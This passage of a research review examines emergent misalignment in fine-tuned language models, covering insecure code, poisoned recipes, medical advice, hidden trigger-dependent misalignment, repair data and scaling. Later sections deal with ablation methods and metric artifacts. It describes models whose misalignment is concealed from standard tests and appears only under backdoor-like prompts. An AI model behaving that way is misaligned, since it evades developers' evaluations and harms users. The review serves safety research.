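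The same problem affects one of the original placebo controls, the insecure code that users requested for educational purposes. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on this code and also found almost no misaligned answers on ordinary prompts. But 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions were placed inside text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both kinds of prompt, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the misalignment. In GPT-4o, the rate with the classroom wording was only 0.3%.

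### Poisonous fish recipes

In the code experiment, the good and bad examples looked completely different. To test whether a subtler distinction could hide misalignment, the same team built a dataset of recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. The team had only 3,000 safe non-fish recipes, so unless they repeated some of these, the 10% mix contained at most about 333 poisonous ones.

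They then asked each test question in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. For GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes, these were three of the results:

| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates are much lower than under the coding prompt, but the questions have little to do with recipes beyond mentioning fishing or seafood. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which broadly misaligned models do worse. A developer who ran both standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

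The two versions were less cleanly separated in GPT-4.1. The main text of *Conditional misalignment* reports no misalignment on ordinary prompts for any mix, but its appendix reports some, which increases with the share of poisonous recipes. At a 10% share, GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions. The appendix is the better guide here because it breaks the results down by question. It suggests that misalignment on ordinary questions starts at a lower share in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

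### Questions that peak and fall

In the insecure-code experiment, the average rate of misaligned answers across all eight questions rose steadily with the share of bad code, but the average hid differences between questions, as it did with steering. When GPT-4o was asked under the coding prompt what it would wish for if it could have anything, it gave fewer misaligned answers at some high shares than at lower ones. On other questions, the rate stayed near zero up to a certain share and then jumped.

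To check that the peaks were real, the team trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Noise alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though eight questions and two GPT models give sixteen curves in which a peak could appear by chance. Testing only the new seeds would be cleanest, because the first three may have drawn attention to the peak.

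The cause is unknown. Models trained on more insecure code might answer in code more often. If the judge doesn't count code as misaligned, the measured rate would then fall even though the models were no safer. Counting code answers separately at each share of insecure code would show whether this happened.

### A nearly flat curve

A model can look safe even when all its fine-tuning data is bad. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of ordinary test questions with that instruction, but only 0.0% to 1.0% without it. They had therefore tied their misalignment to the instruction, even though the training data contained no good examples.

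Saxena then added good medical advice while keeping the number of bad examples constant, as in the second series above. The results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters were nearly flat:

| Benign data | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 18.5% | 0.5% |

The medical dataset had 1,247 harmful examples and only 423 benign ones, so "100%" in the first column appears to mean that Saxena used all 423 benign examples. If so, the share of bad data fell only from 100% to 75%, and the experiment didn't test shares as low as 5% or 20%. Each rate is also based on 400 answers, so the fall from 22.8% to 18.5% could be due to chance. GPT-4o's dose-response curve for the coding prompt was also flat at high shares of bad data and steep below 20%.

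Benign data made more difference for financial advice. With no benign data, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time even without the instruction. With 20% benign data, Saxena reports rates of 0% to 6%, although another sentence in the paper's appendix says the rates stayed as high. If the lower figures are correct, benign data helped where the bad behaviour had spread to ordinary questions, which fits the results with harmless chat.

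### Good data that comes afterwards

A developer might instead try to repair a misaligned model by training it on good data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, misalignment on their test fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%.

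*Conditional misalignment* tested whether such repairs also work when the prompt resembles the bad data. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. Mixing in 20% insecure code led to a far higher rate, 22.3%, although the two-stage training had a larger share of insecure code, 37.5%. The order of the examples therefore made far more difference than the share of bad ones, as it did with backdoors when clean data followed the poison.

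The number of safe examples that seem necessary to realign a model can depend on a detail as minor as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had protected it.

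Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, a second round of risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that response length largely explains the rapid realignment too. Their evidence is clearest for the immunity, because matching the lengths reversed the result of the second round.

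Differences in answer length can also distort a mixing fraction. If 25% of the examples are bad, but the good answers average 300 tokens and the bad ones 100, only 10% of the answer tokens are bad. A model trained on every answer token may therefore receive a much smaller dose than the nominal 25%. It could also learn to recognise safe examples by the style of their long answers. Matching the two sets for length, or at least reporting the bad share in tokens as well as in examples, would remove this confusion.

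### Is any share safe?

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) addresses this question directly, but its accounts of the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data conflict. According to the abstract, these amounts badly damage performance but not moral alignment. In the results section, both effects are insignificant, and in the discussion, dangerous and misaligned outputs rise tenfold. These contradictions make the paper's thresholds too unreliable to use as the basis for a safety limit.

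The smallest effective share in these experiments is about 3%. Betley and colleagues built a dataset of 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and mixed it with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4.1 models trained on this mix and found that 11% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for the same format. Without that request, the models behaved normally. However, training went through the data seven times, so each of the 90 examples had more influence than it would in a single pass.

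None of these experiments shows what 3% or 5% would do in a much larger dataset. Misalignment tied to a prompt format resembles a backdoor, so its threshold might also be closer to a fixed number of misaligned examples than to a fixed share of the data. If so, even a tiny share of a large dataset could be enough.

If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 tries, its true rate of misaligned answers on those questions could still be as high as almost 0.4%. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

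However, a language model wrote the bad data in most of these studies, which made it unusually consistent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed datasets written by people, misalignment increased only slightly and inconsistently. The increases came with incoherent answers, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. A few percent of ordinary human mistakes may well be less dangerous than the same share of deliberately bad advice.

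The evidence supports mixing in good data to reduce misalignment on ordinary questions, but it does not show that any particular percentage of bad data is safe. A developer who suspects a certain kind of bad data should test with prompts that resemble it, which is harder when nobody knows which examples are bad. The toxic persona feature might help, because it rose with 5% bad data on test prompts unrelated to the training data. Measuring it in the models from *Conditional misalignment*, without the coding prompt, would show whether it can reveal misalignment that ordinary questions miss.

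## What does removing a component by degrees reveal that removing it outright does not?

Removing a component outright shows whether a system can work without it, while removing it by degrees can also show how much damage the system tolerates before it fails and whether two abilities decline at different rates. Neither method reveals what a component does if it has a good backup, unless the experimenter also damages the backup. Brain researchers encountered these problems long before anyone ablated a language model.

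### Rats in mazes

In 1929 the American psychologist Karl Lashley published experiments that related rats' errors in mazes to the amount of cortex (the brain's outer layer) he had destroyed. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes a test in which 19 rats learned a maze while healthy and then had between 14% and 50% of their cortex injured. Lashley concluded that the memory was spread across the whole cortex. He claimed that the loss depends on how much tissue is gone (mass action) and that one part of the tissue can do the work of another (equipotentiality).

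*The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces both ideas to the French physiologist Pierre Flourens in 1824. Lashley took them far enough to speculate, according to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, that slicing off the cortex and rotating it 180 degrees might disturb behaviour very little.

Later critics objected that a large lesion hits several specialised areas at once. Suppose the cortex has ten equal areas, and a rat uses four skills to get through a maze, each located in a different area. Each skill lost adds 20 errors. Destroying one area at random adds 8 errors on average, destroying three adds 24 and destroying five adds 40. The average rises in proportion to the number of areas destroyed, as mass action predicts, even though every skill has a fixed location.

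The scatter around the average would separate the two theories. Under pure equipotentiality, every five-area lesion adds about 40 errors. If areas are specialised, one such lesion in 42 spares all four skills and adds no errors, while one in 42 destroys all four and adds 80. An experimenter therefore needs many lesions of the same size in different places, as well as lesions of different sizes.

In real brains, too, the effect of damage depends on how it is distributed as well as how much is destroyed. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, review evidence that damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while damage to both sides can be catastrophic even when the total extent is the same. They found the same difference in a simulated neural network.

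### Double dissociation

A patient can lose one ability and keep another even when both depend on the same part of the brain. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that stops someone running but not walking. Both use the knee, but running demands more of it. As the damage increases, running fails before walking does, so the two abilities have different dose-response curves.

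Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses mainly ability A and another loses mainly ability B. No degree of knee damage would stop someone walking but leave them able to run. Many neuropsychologists have treated this pattern as the best initial evidence that two abilities rely on separate modules.

Experiments on damaged neural networks weakened this argument. In 1991 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice simulated deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "river" as "ocean". *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the experiment in detail. The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words into 68 features of meaning, such as "soft" or "found on farms". Another group of "clean-up" units corrected small errors in the meaning. Hinton and Shallice then removed increasing proportions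 of units or connections, or added noise, and repeated each type of lesion ten times.

Nearly every type of lesion produced both visual errors (reading "cat" as "cot") and errors of meaning (reading "cat" as "dog") more often than expected by chance. A single site of damage could therefore cause both kinds of error, which earlier theories had attributed to separate impairments.

In Hinton and Shallice's network, the share of connections removed was a poor guide to the harm. Removing every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40% of responses correct, while removing only 30% of the connections that carried the spelling into the network left 35.3% correct. The scoring also missed knowledge that had survived, because it counted a response only if the network's output came close enough to one word's meaning. With the clean-up connections removed, 91.7% of the outputs that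 failed this test were still closest to the right category of word, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections running back from the clean-up units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly but at most 34% of the words in any other category. The effect did not appear in a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, so an experimenter who tested only the first network could easily have reported a module for food.

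*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) extended the network to abstract words, which had an average of 4.7 features, against 18.2 for concrete words. Lesions mostly reproduced the usual pattern in patients, who read concrete words better, but severe damage within the meaning system reversed it. A patient known as CAV showed a similar reversal, reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. If milder damage at the same site favours concrete words, the accuracy curves for the two word types cross as damage increases, and two patients could show a double dissociation simply because one has more damage than the other.

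Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined many lesions of equal size in a network with a spelling pathway and a clean-up pathway. As Malharin and colleagues summarise the results, damage to the spelling pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete words, but random lesions to either pathway could do the opposite. Researchers could therefore wrongly infer separate modules from a few unusual patients.

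Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections in steps of 10%. At every level of damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, some copies did worse on abstract words and others did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance more on concrete words than on abstract ones.

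The standard for a dissociation is low, since a copy counts if its error is larger for one type of word, however small the difference. The error measure may also explain part of the deficit for concrete words, which have more features. It is the straight-line distance between the right features and the network's output, so an output with no features is 4.2 away from a word with 18 features but only 2.2 away from a word with 5.

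### Ways to remove a component

In a language model, the usual target is an attention head. Each layer has several of these heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. Both kinds of component write a vector into the residual stream. If a(x) is the vector that a component writes for the input x, an experimenter can replace it with r, chosen in one of three ways:

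| Ablation | Replacement r |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | μ, the component's average output over a reference set of texts |
| Resampled | a(x′), the component's output for a different text x′ |

Any of these can be graded by λ:

a(x) ← (1 − λ)·a(x) + λ·r

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) either keeps or fully removes each component by multiplying its output by a gate of 1 or 0. Allowing gate values between 0 and 1 would make this graded zero ablation.

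The same ablation strength λ changes a head's output by very different amounts depending on the replacement value r. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If one entry of the output averages 10 and varies between 9 and 11, zero ablation shifts it by about 10 and mean ablation by at most 1.

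Experimenters can also remove a single direction from the activations. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, then

h ← h − λ(h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how much of v the activation contains. If h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 7. With λ = 0.5, the activation becomes (2.9, 2.2), which contains 3.5 of v. With λ = 1, it becomes (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Steering adds the same αv to every activation, whereas ablation removes more from activations that contain more of v and leaves those that contain none unchanged. Later layers may write v back into the residual stream, which would make the delivered dose smaller than λ.

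### Depth, extent and hidden backups

The depth of removal, written λ, is how much of each component the experimenter takes away. The extent is how many components the experimenter ablates. Halving each of sixteen heads and deleting eight of them can both be described as removing "half the heads", but the results can be very different.

Suppose two components each contribute 1 (a = b = 1). If they back each other up, the output is min(1, a + b), so a combined contribution of 1 is enough for full output. If they form a chain, the output is a·b.

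| Intervention | Backup: min(1, a + b) | Chain: a·b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Remove b alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shrink both by λ = 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Shrink both by λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shrink both by λ = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

In the backup system, removing either part alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Shrinking *a* alone by degrees would not help, because the output stays at 1 for every λ. Only damage to both parts exposes the backup, and shrinking both by degrees also measures the spare capacity. The output stays at 1 until λ passes 0.5, so half of the combined capacity was spare. This is a true threshold, unlike the steep Hill curve. With three such parts, the threshold would be two thirds.

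Comparing single and joint removals also distinguishes the two systems. In the backup system, the losses from removing each part alone add up to 0, less than the loss of 1 from removing both. In the chain, they add up to 2, more than the loss from removing both.

### Cumulative ablation in image networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set a growing share of the units in image-recognition networks to zero and plotted accuracy against the share removed. They used ten random orders of removal so that no single order determined the curve. Some of the networks had learned true labels, and others had memorised images with randomly shuffled labels. All started near 100% accuracy on their training images, but the memorising networks generally lost accuracy after a smaller share of their units had been removed.

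In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. They used dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels declined much faster than those trained on true ones. Deleting a single unit would not have revealed this pattern. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network copies information across just enough units to survive dropout.

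The work also found that units responding strongly to one class of image mattered no more to the network's overall performance than other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) qualified this by measuring accuracy for each class separately. Removing one unit often reduced accuracy considerably on a few classes, more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

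### Self-repair in a language model

A backup component can also become active only after another component is damaged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model 1,209 factual statements to complete. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with activations resampled from 15 other prompts. They measured each layer's contribution to the logit (the score before softmax) of the model's preferred next token, then checked how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output.

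When a layer was ablated, the preferred token's logit often fell by less than the layer had contributed. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. At middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had contributed 2 points would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

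Dropout cannot explain the self-repair in this case because the model was trained without it, though researchers had earlier suspected that dropout causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident and so favor robustness, but they call this conjecture.

Partial removal could show how much of a layer must be removed before repair begins. Suppose an intact layer contributes 1 point and full removal leaves 0.7 because of repair. If repair is proportional to the damage, half removal leaves 0.85. If repair begins only once more than half of the layer is gone, half removal leaves 0.5, which is worse than full removal. Both cases leave 0.7 at full removal (λ = 1), so an experiment that tests only that point cannot distinguish them. McGrath and colleagues found that repair was roughly proportional to the layer's original contribution, but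 they compared different prompts at full removal and did not vary λ.

### Removing attention heads in groups

Most recent graded studies of language models vary the extent of ablation and remove each head completely. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives a clear example of redundancy. It identified four heads in a model's first layer that seemed to support a particular task, and set them to zero separately and together:

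| Heads removed | Accuracy on the task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 1.725 |
| All four | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The losses from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four together lowers task performance by 69.2 points. The heads therefore partly compensate for one another, although head 15 matters a good deal by itself. In the placebo control, removing four other heads did almost as much harm to ordinary text prediction but none to the task, so general damage cannot explain the 69.2-point loss.

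Accuracy may exaggerate the redundancy, because an answer stays correct until another token has a higher logit. If the right token always leads by 4 logits and removing either of two heads cuts that lead by 3, removing one head changes no answers and removing both changes them all, even though the heads' effects on the lead add. Reporting the logits as well would show how much of the 69-point drop comes from this cutoff.

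*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied groups of connected heads that help predict a random sequence when it repeats. In four models, the damage from removing the five most active heads plus the damage from removing only the rest of the group was well over the damage from removing the whole group. Backups would produce the opposite pattern, so the two parts look more like links in a chain.

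In the same work, how important the group appears depends on the choice of control. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and replacing all of them with their averages destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study. Doing the same to 443 heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%. A control matched for layer as well as number destroyed 90.5%, but it had to include 222 heads from the group because some layers had too few others. Either replacing half of the group is enough to cause nearly all the damage, or heads in those layers matter whether or not they belong to the group. Removing 5%, 10% and 25% of the group, with equally large controls from the same layers, would help distinguish these explanations.

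A large ablation can leave too few heads for a control of the same size. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes the top k heads of each of two types, for every k up to half the model's heads, and compares them with five random sets that exclude both types. In a model with 1,000 heads, if the two types do not overlap, k = 400 leaves only 200 heads for a random set that needs 400.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used four doses. It replaced the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads of each supposed role with their averages, and compared the results with random heads that had no assigned role. The three model families responded differently:

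| Model | Response to ablation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Accuracy fell well below the random control at every dose |
| Llama 3.1 | The effect had already levelled off at 8 heads |
| Mistral | Accuracy fell sharply with both chosen and random heads |

The Qwen3 result supports the proposed roles. In Llama 3.1, the effect had already plateaued at the lowest dose, so researchers would need to remove one, two or four heads to show how the roles differ. Without random controls, researchers could have mistaken Mistral's general fragility for evidence about logic.

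Gradual removal also lets researchers compare different orders of removal. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by whether they mainly combine information or preserve it. Accuracy fell faster when the combining heads were removed first than when the preserving heads or random heads were. This supports the ranking, since the same number of heads was removed at each step in every case.

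*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates increasing fractions of heads in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of these models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times. The experiment can ablate a head on one pass and leave it intact on another, so the fractions are of head uses rather than heads. Removing 10% in a looped model is therefore a different intervention from removing 10% in an ordinary one.

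### Are ablated activations still normal?

Zero ablation may give later layers a value that never occurred in training, such as a zero from a head whose output always lies between 9 and 11. Performance could then fall because later layers process the unfamiliar value badly, even if the head carried no useful information.

Mean ablation is the simplest alternative to zero ablation, but the average may also be a value the head never produces. If a head writes either +1 or −1, for example, its average can be 0. The choice of ablation method can also change the conclusion. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set, so it barely distinguished them. The paper relies on zero ablation instead, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

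Zero can be a less unusual value for a unit than its average output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more harm than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that their units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers had received many zeros in training.

Resampling uses only values that the component produces on real prompts. But a value from another prompt may not fit the rest of the current activations, and it can add wrong information as well as remove the right information. If the model is completing a sentence about France, a head's output from a sentence about Japan might favour Tokyo. Results also vary with the prompt that supplies the replacement, which is why McGrath and colleagues averaged over several.

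Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that reduces average performance the least. Any remaining drop in performance is therefore less likely to come from a badly chosen constant. The method takes more compute because it requires a search for every component or group, and the best constant may still be an unusual activation.

A random ablation of the same size also addresses the objection. It leaves the activations abnormal but shows how much harm an equally large removal does elsewhere. Matching the number of heads is not enough to match size, because some heads write much longer vectors than others. Choosing the control only from heads ranked as unimportant also makes it easier to beat. The random control in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* excludes the 20 highest-ranked components. It also uses a single random seed, so it cannot show how much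 the effect varies between random sets.

Partial removal helps with this problem because a small λ keeps activations close to their usual values. If harm grows steadily from the smallest doses, strange inputs are a less convincing explanation than if the harm appears only near λ = 1. However, small doses have small effects, which take more test prompts to detect.

### A microprocessor with known parts

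Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the reasoning behind lesion experiments on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each lesion, they checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

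Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors one at a time to see which of three games would still run. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. If disabling a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might conclude that the transistor was specific to that game. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game may happen to need an operation that the others do not.

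Weakening each transistor gradually would probably not have corrected the mistake. A digital circuit treats every signal as on or off, so a weakened transistor would tend to work normally until it failed. Even a smooth curve would have shown only how much each game depends on a transistor, not what the transistor does.

Removing several transistors together could have helped show why removing any one of 1,565 transistors seemed harmless. Some may have backups, and the games may never use others. Testing every pair among them would require more than 1.2 million lesions per game. Disabling larger and larger groups would require far fewer lesions, but the experimenter would then have to work out which members of a group had mattered.

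Jonas and Kording thought that if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game, the lesions might have shown which transistors that operation needs.

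## What changes with model size or length of training?

Fine-tuning on insecure code tends to misalign larger models more, and the misalignment tends to appear late in training, after a model has mostly learned the task. Evidence about training length is usually stronger than evidence about size, because a developer can save copies of one model during a training run (checkpoints) and test each one. Models of different sizes usually also differ in their data, the length of their pretraining and their post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant).

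### What a clean series holds fixed

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models that differed in almost nothing but size and training length. All the models used the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same architecture and the same method of splitting text into tokens. The researchers tested checkpoints of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They also trained 28 smaller models separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. A checkpoint can't fully replace a separate run, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the rate is still high at the halfway point.

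Du and colleagues plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss and found that models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss. Loss therefore works like a delivered dose here, and model size and training length are two ways to change it.

The shared curve depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern across sizes and architectures, but only while the composition of the data stays fixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a model trained only on web text scaled normally on general questions, but its scores on code and mathematics fell towards chance. If a developer gives its larger models more code to read, a plot of coding ability against size combines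 the effects of model size and training data.

To isolate the effect of model size, fine-tuning experiments would also need the same post-training and fine-tuning examples at every size. The learning rate is harder to hold fixed, because a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one.

### Insecure code in thirteen models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest comparison of emergent misalignment across model sizes in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for nearly all the open models.

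The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the average score of the secure-code model minus that of the insecure-code model, so a positive number means insecure code harmed alignment more than secure code did.

| Open model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
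|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Six others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.29 | −0.48 to 0.35 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. None of the effects in the last row was significant.

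Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent if a model becomes significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this definition. Three more models became significantly more misaligned with one seed. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, they report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the average effect (p = 0.012).

### Is there a threshold at 200 billion parameters?

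Because both consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters, Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment requires a minimum capacity. Twelve models from four families are too few to locate such a threshold, and this one depends heavily on a single result. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). A slightly lower p-value would have made it consistent and lowered the apparent threshold to 70 billion parameters. Its average effect was 1.53, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12.

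Models of the same size also differed widely. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters were about 1.5 points apart, a bigger gap than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. One is a base model and the other is post-trained, which may explain the difference. But post-training doesn't always protect a model, since the post-trained DeepSeek model was more affected than its base version.

The sizes of some models are uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count, so the analysis uses an outside estimate of 200 billion. Both consistent models are mixtures of experts, and the analysis counts all of their parameters. Counting only the parameters active for each token would make both models count as much smaller.

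The correlation is more robust than the threshold, but it also depends on a few models. The results for individual seeds give a correlation of about 0.79, somewhat higher than the published figure. Without GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models, it drops to about 0.5, which could easily be chance with ten models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models, or differences between model families, could explain the result.

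In the same paper's second experiment, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, including the one with 4 billion parameters. This result is the best reason not to treat small models as safe. The effect still grew with size (r = 0.90), so size may affect how strongly a model responds even if there is no minimum size for a response. Part of this misalignment may be less surprising, because several test sentences concern human safety, which is close to what the medical data taught.

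### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Each fine-tuning run on code lasted about 40 steps. For the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By that point the models had learned an average of 93% of the task, measured by how far the security of their code had fallen. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 87% and 75%.

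In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the safe checkpoint came at step 8. In the remaining 32 steps, the model learned only 7% of the task but developed nearly all of its misalignment. A developer who tested only the finished model would have concluded that it learned the task and became misaligned at the same time.

OpenAI does not give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This shrank the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. The number of steps is thus only the applied dose of training, since how far those steps move the model also depends on the learning rate.

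The search for a safe checkpoint is a little too lenient. It works backwards from the end of training and accepts the first checkpoint without a significant difference, so a late checkpoint can pass by chance. A real difference may also be too small to reach significance.

A checkpoint can pass the ordinary test and still misbehave under other prompts, as models trained on diluted insecure code did. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under an "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek model's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the secure-code version and 52% to 53% for the fully trained one. Early stopping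 seems to have prevented much of the misalignment in DeepSeek but mostly hidden it in Qwen.

Early stopping also failed with the medical data. Misalignment appeared, on average, after 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model reached 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. Early stopping works when a model learns the narrow task before it becomes misaligned, which is less likely when the task resembles the behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

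### How a metric can create a jump

Apparent thresholds in size can also come from the way researchers score answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. These abilities worried safety researchers because a dangerous one might appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring metric.

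Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Counting wrong tokens instead gives an average of 10(1 − p):

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
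| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The last column falls steadily from the first row, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model at 0.60 per token would more likely than not score zero, and an experimenter might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

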